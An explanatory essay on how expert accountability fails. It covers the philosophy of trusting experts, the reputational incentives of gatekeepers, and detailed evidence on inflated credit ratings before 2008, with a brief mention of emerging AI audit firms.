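# How Expert Accountability Breaks Down: Credit Ratings, Delegated Aircraft Certification and Captured Regulators, and What They Imply for AI Oversight

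## Why people rely on experts they cannot check

Expert accountability is the set of arrangements that lets people act on the judgement of specialists whose work they cannot inspect. An investor buys a bond without reading the thousands of home loans behind it, a passenger boards an aircraft without examining its flight-control software, and a patient takes a new medicine without seeing the trial data. They rely on a credit rating agency, an aviation authority and a drug regulator to have checked for them. Each of these bodies is a *checker*, meaning anyone whose judgement others rely on instead of checking for themselves. The *checked party* is the company or person whose product, accounts or conduct the checker judges. An *accountability structure* is the incentives, access, rules and penalties that give outsiders a reason to believe the checker. When one of these structures fails, it tends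 to fail many people at once, because they all relied on the same judgement.

### Believing on someone else's evidence

Most of what an educated person believes rests on evidence that only other people hold. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) illustrated this with a list of his own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. In each case, he had good reason to believe that somebody else had good reasons for the belief.

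Hardwig admits that this is an odd sort of reason. A patient who learns that her cardiologist has studied her heartbeat learns something about the cardiologist, but that does not strengthen the case for the diagnosis. A chain of such reasons must also end with someone who has the evidence, or it supports nothing.

Hardwig thinks that a person who tried to study every matter and decide for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than before. Often the layperson has not done the inquiry, could not do it, could not judge its quality, and might not understand it at all. Specialists are in the same position towards one another. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after a similar effort on the equipment, and separate groups then searched more than two million pictures for 47 events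 of the kind they wanted. Hardwig reports that many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own article was produced.

Asking a second expert about the first helps up to a point. The layperson must then rely on the second expert's judgment of the first, so in Hardwig's view she has extended and refined her dependence on experts but not escaped it. Rating agencies and drug regulators are intermediaries in such chains.

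Hardwig does allow an exception that is central to much of this subject. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These accusations matter less among specialists, because a biased physicist's peers can test his argument and find him out. A layperson cannot test it, so she has to judge the expert in large part by his motives and circumstances.

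### Judging the conditions instead of the answer

Hardwig called this kind of trust blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought the word too strong, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking one expert better placed than another. He considered a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, says she can try to settle the question herself or try to assess the experts. The first option is hopeless almost by definition, since she lacks the training that gives the experts their edge. For the second, she can examine how each answer came about, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she can use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials from third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

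Experts' arguments help a novice least in deciding whom to trust, because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. She can notice when one side always has a reply and the other never does, but practised witnesses can seem well informed just by speaking smoothly.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert, but they take time to build. An ordinary person today can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things gives people reason to believe the next prediction. Experts who check things for others, such as credit raters and drug regulators, are harder to judge this way because it becomes clear only slowly, or never, whether they were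 right. A bond can take years to default, and if a medicine slightly raises the rate of a common illness, there may be no patient who can show that it made them ill.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems when they copy one another, and Goldman uses elementary probability to show why. Suppose, with invented figures, that a competent rating agency calls a bond safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 30% of the time when it is not. Its approval multiplies the odds that the bond is safe by 90/30, or three. If a second, equally competent agency works independently, its approval triples the odds again, to nine times the starting odds. If the second agency instead follows the first 80% of the time whether the bond is safe or not, its agreement multiplies the odds by 80/80, or one, and the investor learns nothing new. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads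 is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions never add weight, and he argues that Goldman's formal proof needs an assumption Goldman is not entitled to. Even if Coady is right, the practical question for anyone reassured by two approvals is still whether the second checker did anything that would have exposed a mistake by the first.

Experts' interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out about them. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that money influenced anyone's judgement, since companies may choose to fund research on drugs they already expect to do well. But even a reader who knows nothing of oncology can and should consider who funded a favourable report when deciding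 how much to trust it.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill extended these questions from individual experts to institutions. O'Neill (2002) conceded in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that there is no complete answer to who guards the guardians, because every safeguard against betrayal ultimately depends on someone's trustworthiness. If a new body is appointed to inspect the auditors, somebody has to vouch for that body. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she said accountability should give professionals a reason to perform well, by finding and punishing those who do not, and give non-experts evidence for deciding whom to trust.

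A system can fail at either job. Schools under pressure to raise exam grades have reason to pick the easier exam. Patients sign consent forms they cannot follow, so a form meant to inform them ends up protecting the doctor. O'Neill proposes "intelligent accountability", in which independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence do the judging. She also points out that two or three decades of growing audit brought falling trust, as measured by polls. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, by her own argument, polls record attitudes and are a poor guide to whether anyone deserves trust.

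### Gatekeepers and what they stand to lose

Lawyers and economists asked why a checker would tell the truth at all. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who could have prevented a wrong but neither committed it nor chiefly profited from it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. A *gatekeeper* in this sense is a private checker whose approval a company needs to enter a market. Its power comes from being able to refuse, since a company cannot sell its shares to the public if no auditor will sign its accounts. Writers use the term loosely, and Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, finds it applied to investment banks, securities analysts and even independent board members.

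The classic reason for believing a gatekeeper is that it usually has less to gain from a client's misconduct than the client does, and more to lose. It works for many clients over many years, and all of them pay for its good name. Its *reputational capital* is the future business it would lose if the market learnt that it was lenient or careless. In *Understanding Enron*, the law professor John Coffee describes auditors, analysts and lawyers as professionals who pledge this capital to vouch for information. He treats Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as the model case of "gatekeeper failure", but grants that such a peculiar company cannot by itself prove a general failure of corporate governance.

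### The honesty condition

The argument from reputation fits on one line. A checker has reason to stay honest when

p × V > g

where p is the chance that someone detects its leniency, V is the future business it would then lose, and g is what it gains by being lenient. Langenbucher states the idea in words, as accumulated reputational capital that exceeds the one-time gain from misrepresenting a client. That comparison of V with g alone is correct only if detection is certain. Leniency that nobody notices costs nothing, so the loss has to shrink in proportion to the chance of discovery.

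In a hypothetical example, a rating agency has a 10% chance of being caught if it passes a bad product, and being caught would cost it $20 million in future business. Its expected loss from leniency is therefore $2 million. If passing the product brings in $1 million, the agency is $1 million better off being honest. If the market then booms and the same leniency wins deals worth $3 million, the agency is $1 million better off being lenient, even though its staff are no less honest and its reputation is worth as much as before. Honesty would become more profitable again if the chance of detection rose above 15%, or if the business at stake rose above $30 million.

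A boom can also reduce the expected loss. While prices rise, borrowers in difficulty can sell or refinance instead of defaulting, so bad ratings are harder to detect. If the chance of detection drops from 10% to 4%, the expected loss falls to $0.8 million, and even the old gain of $1 million is enough to tempt an agency. But a boom that everyone expects to last also makes future business more valuable, which raises the expected loss. The condition fails when the gain grows faster than the expected loss, and economists have modelled when this happens at rating agencies.

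Langenbucher collects critics' objections to every part of the reputation argument. For many kinds of gatekeeper, the market cannot reliably tell, even afterwards, that the gatekeeper failed. One client's fees can become worth more to a firm than the rest of its business, especially if the firm also sells that client consulting. And a firm near the end of its life, or an employee near the end of a job, has little future business left to protect. *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* (Lynch 2009), a study of rating agencies, opens with a December 2006 email from an agency manager to a colleague about the market in repackaged debt. The manager hoped they would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Staff who had left by then would bear little of the agency's loss.

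Legal liability can increase what a checker stands to lose, because one that is exposed has to pay damages as well as losing business. According to Langenbucher, some scholars would make these gatekeepers pay only for negligence and rely on public oversight for the rest, while others want liability without proof of fault, but with caps.

The condition covers only the checker's motive. An honest checker with a poor model or too little time will still pass bad products. The condition also fits government agencies only loosely, because a regulator has no customers to lose. Its budget, its standing and its officials' later careers take the place of V and g.

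### The parts of the structure, and three cases

How well an accountability structure works depends on six parts. The first two, payment and choice, mostly affect g, the checker's gain from being agreeable. Payment is whose money supports the checker. Choice is whether a company can take its business to a more agreeable checker, which gives every checker more to gain by being agreeable. The third part, obligatory reliance, affects V, the value of the checker's reputation. Where a law or contract makes people use an approval whatever they think of it, the checker loses less if its reputation is damaged. The fourth is who does the inspection, which can be the checked party's own staff. The fifth is evidence and time, which limit what even a willing inspector can find. The sixth is loyalty, or whose interests the checker serves, which can drift towards the industry (regulatory capture) without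 anyone calculating what they would gain.

In the years before 2008, sellers of mortgage-backed securities paid the agencies to rate those securities, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Lynch argues that this conflict of interest led agencies to give inflated ratings, and that investors therefore underestimated the risk.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, in which Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the agency's behalf.

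Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration fees that help fund the review of their products, and the agency has worked to target dates for its decisions. The fees paid for more reviewers and faster decisions, but the arrangement also started a long debate about whether reviewers miss dangers when they work to a deadline.

A newer market is forming for checking AI systems. Langenbucher sorts the checkers into established audit firms that sell "AI audits", small newcomers that specialise in a technical question or a particular law, and public or publicly accredited bodies. She doubts that the strict liability some scholars want for financial gatekeepers would suit AI checkers, and instead favours accreditation, independence rules and disclosure of how they test.

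## Payment by the party being judged: credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The highest grade is AAA, and anything below BBB- is junk. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. They describe their ratings as opinions, not guarantees, but Darcy's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis* notes a popular belief that AAA debt essentially never defaults. This was nearly true for company bonds. In Moody's records for 1970 to 2007, the chance that an AAA company bond would be in default a year later was approximately 0.0%.

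Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings. Since then the agencies have charged the issuer, the company or bank that sells the bond. The issuer wants a high grade because that lowers its borrowing costs, and if it dislikes the grade it can take its next bond to another agency. Darcy describes a consensus before the crisis that this conflict of interest had not compromised the ratings. An agency that rated thousands of companies could risk annoying any one of them. Its newer business, structured finance, had a few large clients. Banks pooled loans and divided the payments into slices of different risk, called tranches, and the same few banks came back with deal after deal.

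### How an agency rated a pool of mortgages

Pagano and Volpin's *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options* (2010) examines a 2006 deal in which Goldman Sachs bought 3,949 home loans, worth $881 million in total, from one of the largest American lenders to subprime borrowers (people with problems in their credit history). Goldman then sold the loans to a company that existed only to own them, which paid for them by selling securities to investors. Debt payments took about 42% of the average borrower's income, but that figure is based on partial information because only 52% of the loans had full documentation of the borrower's income and assets. According to Darcy, the rating agencies did not verify what issuers told them.

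The securities came in 17 tranches. Homeowners' payments went first to the most senior tranche, then to the others in order of seniority, so the lowest tranche took losses first. Five senior tranches had AAA ratings and made up almost 80% of the money. Below them were nine tranches rated from AA+ to BBB-, two junk tranches, and one unrated tranche that the bank did not sell to the public.

The agency had to decide how much of the deal must sit below a tranche for that tranche to earn a given grade. It used a computer model to estimate, from the features of the loans, how many borrowers would default and how much a lender would recover by selling their houses. It also estimated how large total losses could get in a slump. In a deal with 20% of the money below the AAA tranches, and ignoring any spare interest, half of the borrowers must default before AAA investors lose money if each default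 costs 40% of the loan. If house prices fall so far that each default costs 60%, a third is enough.

In *The CDO Machine*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) describes agencies setting guidelines for the collateral and the size of the tranches "in close consultation with the underwriters", the banks that arranged the deals. Pagano and Volpin point out that because a grade covers a range of risk, a friendly agency can tell the bank how to shape each tranche so that it only just qualifies. Investors who buy "AAA" then mostly get the riskiest securities that the label allows. A bank could improve a tranche's grade by moving a few million dollars from one tranche to another, whereas a company seeking a better grade for its bonds would have to change its business.

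The agency was paid at the end, and usually only if it published the rating. The fee was up to $135,000 for a mortgage-backed security and up to $750,000 for the more complicated securities that banks built out of other securities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). The subcommittee also reports that the three agencies' combined yearly revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex products. By 2006, Pagano and Volpin report, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured finance and 32% from its traditional business, rating company bonds.

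### Why a senior tranche looks safe

Banks could make AAA securities out of risky loans because borrowers do not usually all default at once. Suppose a bank pools two $100 loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and sells two tranches of $100 each. The senior tranche receives the first $100 the loans pay, and the junior tranche receives the rest. The junior tranche loses everything if either loan defaults, but the senior tranche loses only if both do.

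If the loans default independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the senior tranche is much safer than either loan, which has a 10% chance of failing. If the loans always fail together, perhaps because both borrowers work at the same factory, the senior tranche also fails 10% of the time and is as risky as either loan.

Real loans lie somewhere in between. Where q is the chance that each loan defaults and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two defaults, the chance that both default is

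q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

For loans with a 10% chance of default, this puts the senior tranche's risk at 1% if the correlation is 0, 1.9% at 0.1, 3.7% at 0.3 and 10% at 1. An agency that assumes no correlation when the true figure is 0.1 will understate the senior tranche's risk by almost half, even if it is right about every individual loan. Mistakes about the loans also cause proportionally larger mistakes about the senior tranche. If a recession doubles each loan's chance of default to 20%, the senior tranche's risk quadruples to 4%, even if the defaults stay independent.

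Pooling the two loans does not reduce their expected loss, which is $20 whatever the correlation between them. Tranching only determines who bears that loss. If the loans default independently, the senior tranche bears $1 of it and the junior tranche bears $19. If they default together, each tranche bears $10.

Tranches with middling grades such as BBB were hard to sell, so banks bought up the BBB tranches of many mortgage deals, pooled them, and divided the pool into new tranches, according to the FCIC. This product was called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, and the agencies rated most of it AAA. In the two-loan example, each junior tranche fails 19% of the time if its loans are independent. A bank can pool two such tranches, from separate pairs of loans, and create a new senior tranche that fails only when both of them do. If all four loans are independent, that happens 0.19 ×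 0.19, or about 3.6%, of the time. But if all four loans fail together, the new tranche fails 10% of the time.

The securities firms argued that if one mortgage security went bad, a second had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time, and the agencies agreed. Good loans in one region were supposed to offset losses in another. When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted in large numbers in every region with many risky loans, and the securities turned out to be highly correlated.

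### The collapse of the AAA ratings

In January 2008 there were 12 AAA-rated companies in the world and 64,000 AAA-rated structured securities, according to Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, whom Pagano and Volpin quote. The rating agencies had told investors that AAA meant the same thing for both.

Some of the ratings lasted only months. The New York Times (2008) followed another Goldman pool, made up of $338 million in second mortgages to subprime borrowers. Moody's and S&P rated its safest slice, worth $165 million, AAA on 17 August 2006. Eight months later Moody's warned investors that it might downgrade that slice.

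The mass downgrades began in July 2007, when Moody's and S&P cut the ratings of hundreds of subprime mortgage securities within a few days. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to the Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 structured-finance tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

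The subcommittee's most quoted finding is that the agencies eventually cut to junk more than 90% of the AAA ratings they had given to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. All 75 of the AAA securities issued in 2006 from loans by Long Beach, the subprime arm of the bank Washington Mutual, fell to junk. These figures do not show how much money AAA investors finally lost, because an agency can cut a senior tranche to junk when it expects a loss of only a few cents on the dollar. Market prices overstate the loss because they also reflected panic and a shortage of buyers. The cost of insuring AAA mortgage securities against default implied that they lost 70% of their value between January 2007 and December 2008. Even so, the agencies had put the 2006 and 2007 securities in the same class as bonds that almost never default, and they had to reverse that judgement for nearly all of them.

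The two official inquiries assign the agencies different roles in the crisis. The subcommittee called the July 2007 downgrades its most immediate cause, since they shocked the market and made holders sell assets that had lost their investment grade. The FCIC concluded that the collapse of the housing bubble triggered it. These accounts are compatible, because the downgrades were a response to mortgage defaults. If the early ratings had been lower, though, there would have been less to downgrade and fewer buyers for the loans.

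### What the agencies' staff knew and wrote

The subcommittee obtained internal emails showing that agency staff knew their ratings would not "hold". Some had put off tougher criteria to "massage the … numbers to preserve market share". When the agencies did revise their models to allow for riskier mortgages, they often failed to apply the new models to securities they had already rated. They also helped banks get deals to market before the tougher criteria took effect. A bank that hurries to sell under the old criteria presumably expects a lower rating under the new ones, and the agency helping it knows this.

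An S&P memorandum of July 2004 gave "Client Value Managers", the commercial staff who looked after client relationships, a formal role in discussions of the rating criteria. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) quotes the memorandum, which the US Justice Department later used in its lawsuit against the agency.

This is strong evidence that the agencies discussed market share when deciding how strict to be, but weaker evidence about how many ratings changed as a result. Investigators choose the worst emails from a very large number, and a worried analyst's message does not show what grade a deal would have received from an agency with no interest in the fee, which would take a comparison to establish.

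### Tests of whether payment mattered

The nearest thing to an experiment comes from the 1970s, when Moody's had started charging issuers but S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same company bonds and found that S&P's were lower. After S&P switched to charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The rise was concentrated in bonds that were likely to earn S&P larger fees or came from weaker issuers. Comparing S&P with Moody's rules out anything that affected both agencies, such as the state of the economy. But the study covers one switch by one agency, for ordinary company bonds, three decades before the subprime boom.

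Efing and Hau tested whether issuers of structured finance securities got better ratings from the agencies to which they brought more business. Bank of America, for instance, brought $157 billion of securities to S&P between 1999 and 2011 but only $89 billion to Fitch. To compare whole deals, they calculated the extra interest investors typically demanded for each grade and averaged it across a deal's tranches, so better ratings gave a lower figure. They compared the ratings that different agencies gave to the same issuer's deals, adjusting for guarantees, cash reserves, the number of tranches and the share of loans in arrears.

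Across 1,404 pairings of a deal with an agency, a typical increase in shared business (one standard deviation) went with 41% less extra interest, or 0.06% instead of 0.10% for an average deal. All three agencies favoured their bigger clients. The favours were larger in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 and for complex deals with many tranches, where outsiders would find them harder to spot.

This is limited evidence about the American collapse, because only 52 of the 672 deals were North American and the rest were European. The cause could also run the other way. An issuer may bring more business to the agency whose model happens to rate its loans highly, so that high ratings attract business without anyone at the agency bending a rule. This would still be a fault in a system that lets issuers choose their agency, and investors would be no better off.

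Since May 2010, India's securities regulator has required rating agencies to disclose what share of their income from each issuer comes from services other than ratings, such as consulting and risk management. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) uses these disclosures to compare the ratings that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year. An agency that sold the firm such services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as AA- to AA. The gap was larger when the firm paid more.

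Baghai and Becker found that agencies' advisory clients defaulted more often within a year than other firms with the same grade, which suggests that the agencies rated these clients too generously. If the higher grades had been deserved because the agencies knew these firms better, the two groups would have defaulted at about the same rate. The sample covers ordinary debt and excludes structured finance, but the result is the best evidence here that the higher grades were errors in the clients' favour and not just differences of opinion.

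Griffin and Tang (2012), as summarised by Efing and Hau, found that agencies subjectively adjusted the output of their own computer models for CDOs, and that larger adjustments went with more severe downgrades later. The adjustments tended to make the AAA slice larger than the model alone would allow. Human judgement is a normal part of rating, and a good analyst may know something the model leaves out. But if the adjustments had reflected such knowledge, the deals with the biggest ones should not have done worse.

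Efing and Hau also cite Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), who compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a small agency funded by its subscribers. The subscriber-funded ratings were timelier and more accurate. The two firms differ in more than who pays them, so the comparison supports the other findings but is limited evidence on its own.

### The case for honest error

The agencies argue in their defence that they misjudged the housing market along with nearly everyone else. Moody's chief executive told senators in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* that the company was not satisfied with its performance. Moody's told the House of Representatives in October 2008 that it had published warnings about subprime loans from July 2003 and had adjusted its assumptions as lending standards fell.

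The best evidence for honest error is that people who earned no rating fees made the same mistake with their own firms' money. The FCIC found that the greatest losses on CDOs fell on the banks that arranged the deals, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on insurers such as AIG, which had promised to cover other investors' losses. These firms believed their models and kept exposure to the tranches they thought safest. If only the agencies had been corrupt, we would expect the bankers who knew the deals best to have sold everything they could.

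That argument is good but not conclusive. The bankers who built the securities earned bonuses on the volume of deals, so they could profit even if their employer later lost money. Some buyers also deferred to the ratings instead of judging the securities themselves. Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, told the FCIC that he relied on the rating agencies and that the consistency of their ratings had lulled him. When investors copy the agencies, their agreement does not show that the agencies' mistake was reasonable. The same applies to the second agency's rating that most CDOs carried, since the two agencies tended to agree.

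The danger was visible at the time. Washington Mutual's top executives said in early 2005 that the state of the housing market "signifies a bubble". *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the subcommittee's report, found that analysts inside Moody's and S&P were aware of lax lending and poor-quality loans in the years before the crisis. An agency could still have believed in good faith that its cushions against losses were thick enough.

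The statistical tests only partly separate the two explanations. A shared mistake about house prices would inflate every agency's ratings, but it cannot explain why an issuer got better grades where it did more business, or why paying clients defaulted more often than others with the same grade, so honest error was not the only cause. But the measured favouritism was small. Baghai and Becker found a gap of 0.3 notches, while a fall from AAA to junk is at least ten. On these numbers, favouritism towards particular clients explains little of the collapse.

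The numbers probably understate the effect of payment because they compare clients with one another. If an agency loosened its criteria for every bank to keep their business, that leniency would not show up in these comparisons. Efing and Hau say that they measure only relative favours, and that issuers with weak ties to an agency may also have received inaccurate ratings.

Both explanations can also be true of the same rating. An analyst may sincerely assume that defaults in Florida and California are mostly unrelated. Whether the agency pays someone to test that assumption, and how fast it acts on a bad result, depends partly on how much revenue a stricter model would cost it. The delays in the subcommittee's emails fit this account, in which the error about house prices caused most of the damage and the fees gave the agencies a reason not to look for it. No available study can show how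 much sooner an agency without that financial interest would have found the error.

### Why reputation did not keep the agencies honest

The agencies had always argued that their reputation was worth more to them than any client, which amounted to claiming that they met the honesty condition, p × V > g. After the crisis, economists modelled rating agencies to find out when this condition fails.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) model a market in which investors cannot tell whether an agency is committed to honesty or is honest only while that is profitable. They find that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex products. A simplified example with invented figures shows why. An agency earns $100 million a year, and its future business is worth $1 billion regardless of where its income comes from. Being lenient carries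 a 3% chance of losing all of that business, an expected loss of $30 million. Being strict means turning away half of its structured deals. If structured finance brings in a tenth of its income, strictness costs $5 million a year and the agency stays honest. If it brings in seven tenths, strictness costs $35 million and leniency is more profitable.

In the model, a rating agency is most tempted to inflate its ratings when its reputation is good, because investors then believe what it publishes. After a scandal it has to be strict for a while to win back their trust, and then the temptation returns. Reputation would therefore restrain an agency most just after a scandal.

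In the model of Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), some investors understand the rating agencies' incentives and others take ratings at face value. An agency can gain by inflating ratings if enough investors are trusting, and it risks its reputation only if the security then fails. In a boom, few securities fail and more investors are trusting, so agencies gain most from inflating ratings when the market is growing fastest. Letting issuers pick the most favourable of several ratings makes the problem worse.

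As this model predicts, Efing and Hau found larger favours in 2004 to 2006. But they found favours in other years too, and a single boom is a weak test of the model. Staffing may also make ratings worse during booms. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2013), whom Efing and Hau cite, add that competition for the best analysts is tough in good times, so an agency may have weaker staff just when it is rating the most deals.

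Not all investors trusted the ratings. He, Qian and Strahan (2012), another study that Efing and Hau discuss, found that buyers demanded higher interest on mortgage securities from issuers with a large market share. The higher interest looks like an allowance for inflated ratings, and a large enough allowance would have removed most of the benefit to issuers. Pagano and Volpin explain that issuers could still gain because some buyers were naive and some fund managers' pay rewarded them for taking risks. Other institutions had rules that let them buy only highly rated securities, so they needed high ratings whether or not they believed them.

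Moody's operating profit shows how much the failure cost an agency. It rose from $541 million at the beginning of 2003 to $1,439 million in the third quarter of 2007, then fell to $683 million by the third quarter of 2009. Much of that fall came from the disappearance of structured finance, and an honest agency would have lost that business too. Even at that low point, Moody's earned a 40% return on its assets, against 6% at the financial data company Reuters.

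## Letting the checked party choose its checker

An issuer that pays for its rating usually also chooses the agency, but paying and choosing can be separated. For example, a government could make factories pay for inspections but pick the inspectors itself. Most measurements of bias at rating agencies come from markets where issuers did both, so some of the bias attributed to the fee may come from the issuer's choice of agency.

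In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which issuers would pay upfront, whatever grade they received. Pagano and Volpin doubted that upfront fees would achieve much, even alongside a ban on publishing only the best of several ratings, because an issuer could compare the agencies' models and keep taking its business to the most generous agency. That agency's income would still depend on the grades it gave, even though no single fee did.

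### Honest raters and inflated ratings

Issuers can get inflated ratings even from agencies that never relax their standards, by asking several agencies for a rating and publishing only the most favourable. This is called *rating shopping*. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former head of Moody's, as saying that a bank that disagreed with the agency could "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor".

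Suppose an issuer asks two agencies to rate its bond and publishes only the higher rating. Neither agency favours the issuer. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch, so about two ratings in three fall within a notch of the correct grade. The higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Since the average of the two is correct in the long run, the bias is half the average gap. That gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13 notches, so the published rating is about 0.56 notch too high on average.

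With three agencies, the published rating is on average about 0.85 notch too high. It is above the correct grade seven times in eight, because it is too low only when all three agencies rate too low. Nobody has lied, and an inspector who checked all of one agency's ratings, published and unpublished, would find no bias.

Even with issuers paying, upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore looked for something that could have made shopping matter more, and proposed that assets had become more complex. Honest analysts can disagree more about a complicated security, which gives the issuer a wider range of ratings to choose from. In the example, the bias grows in proportion to the size of the errors. If a bond is so simple that the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of only 0.2 notch, choosing the better of two ratings adds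 about 0.11 notch.

Independence makes two checkers' agreement more informative, but it has a cost here. If the issuer shows an investor only the better of two ratings, independence works against her, because it widens the gap. If the correlation between two agencies' errors is ρ, the bias is

σ × √((1 − ρ)/π)

where σ is the standard deviation of each agency's errors. With a one-notch σ, the bias is 0.56 notch at a correlation of 0, 0.40 at 0.5, and nothing at 1, when both agencies always make the same mistake.

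Some economists think ratings shopping would be harmless if issuers had to disclose every rating they asked for, because an investor who knew that an issuer had asked three agencies could subtract 0.85 notch from the published rating and be no worse off. Before the 2010 reforms, a bank that disliked a rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden.

Shopping among honest agencies cannot explain the mortgage collapse by itself. For the highest of three honest ratings to lift a junk security the ten or more notches to AAA, the agencies' errors would need a standard deviation of about 12 notches, and ratings that inaccurate would be useless.

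### Agencies that loosen their standards

*Catering* means that an agency loosens its own standards to win or keep business. It depends on shopping, because an agency has no reason to give way unless the client can go elsewhere. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) includes accounts of this pressure from two former managers at Moody's. Eric Kolchinsky told the FCIC that while he ran the team rating CDOs, he could refuse only one deal, a particularly questionable one. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt told the commission that banks threatened to drop an agency from a deal as leverage on whatever issue concerned them.

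The banks could also carry information between competing agencies. S&P would not discuss its assumptions with Moody's, but a banker could share selected parts of one agency's preliminary view with the other.

Disclosing every rating the issuer asked for is enough to correct the bias only if agencies hold to their standards. If they cater to issuers, the unpublished ratings are inflated too, or do not exist because the stricter agency has already raised its rating to match. An investor who sees two AAA ratings then cannot know that one agency's model supported a lower one.

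### Telling shopping from catering

Griffin and colleagues tested the two explanations on CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Moody's and S&P both rated about 85%, by value, of the AAA tranches that either rated. Where both rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other agreed for 96% of the value. This agreement would be reassuring if the agencies had reached it independently.

The researchers then looked at 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies gave these deals identical grades, but on the same deal their estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57%. When the researchers put both sets of assumptions through the same model, these differences changed the share of the deal that could be rated AAA by six percentage points on average.

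The agencies bridged the gap between the AAA share their models allowed and the share they approved with the kind of subjective adjustment that Griffin and Tang had found in their earlier study. If an agency's model allows 70% of a deal to be AAA and the agency approves 80%, the adjustment is ten percentage points. If the agency is judging independently, the size of the adjustment should not depend on what a competitor's model would allow.

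Each agency tended to adjust its result upwards when its competitor's model allowed more of a deal to be rated AAA. When Moody's model allowed ten percentage points more than S&P's, S&P raised its own result by about seven points, with the deal's riskiness held constant. When S&P's model allowed ten points more, Moody's raised its result by about 3.5 points. The figures for Moody's are less certain because it did not publish its model's results, so Griffin and colleagues had to rebuild the model from its documentation.

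S&P's adjustments also followed Moody's model when Moody's was stricter, though less strongly. This fits catering less well, because an agency has no competitive reason to adjust its result in that case. Griffin and colleagues think that banks usually designed their deals around Moody's model, which would explain why S&P appeared to follow Moody's in both directions. The AAA share of a typical deal was 6.5 percentage points from what Moody's model allowed and 8.4 points from what S&P's allowed. Another possibility is that Moody's model included something that S&P's model left out but S&P's analysts knew about.

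Later downgrades also give little sign that the analysts knew better than their models. A one-standard-deviation increase in S&P's adjustment raised the odds of a later S&P downgrade by 93%, and for Moody's the figure was between 32% and 42%. When S&P had originally judged a deal's assets to be riskier than Moody's had, it also tended to downgrade that deal further than Moody's did. Once there was no new business to compete for, each agency moved back towards its own first assessment. This is good evidence that competition raised the ratings, although the data don't include everything the analysts knew.

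Griffin and colleagues also found that deals rated by only one of the agencies were safer than deals rated by both. Their odds of an event of default, meaning a breach of conditions set out in the prospectus such as a missed interest payment, were roughly a third as high. If agencies never catered to issuers, deals with two ratings should have been safer, because they had passed two honest tests instead of one. Investors seem to have believed they were safer, since they accepted about 0.04 percentage points less interest on them. On a typical deal, that was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, three times the fee for a second rating.

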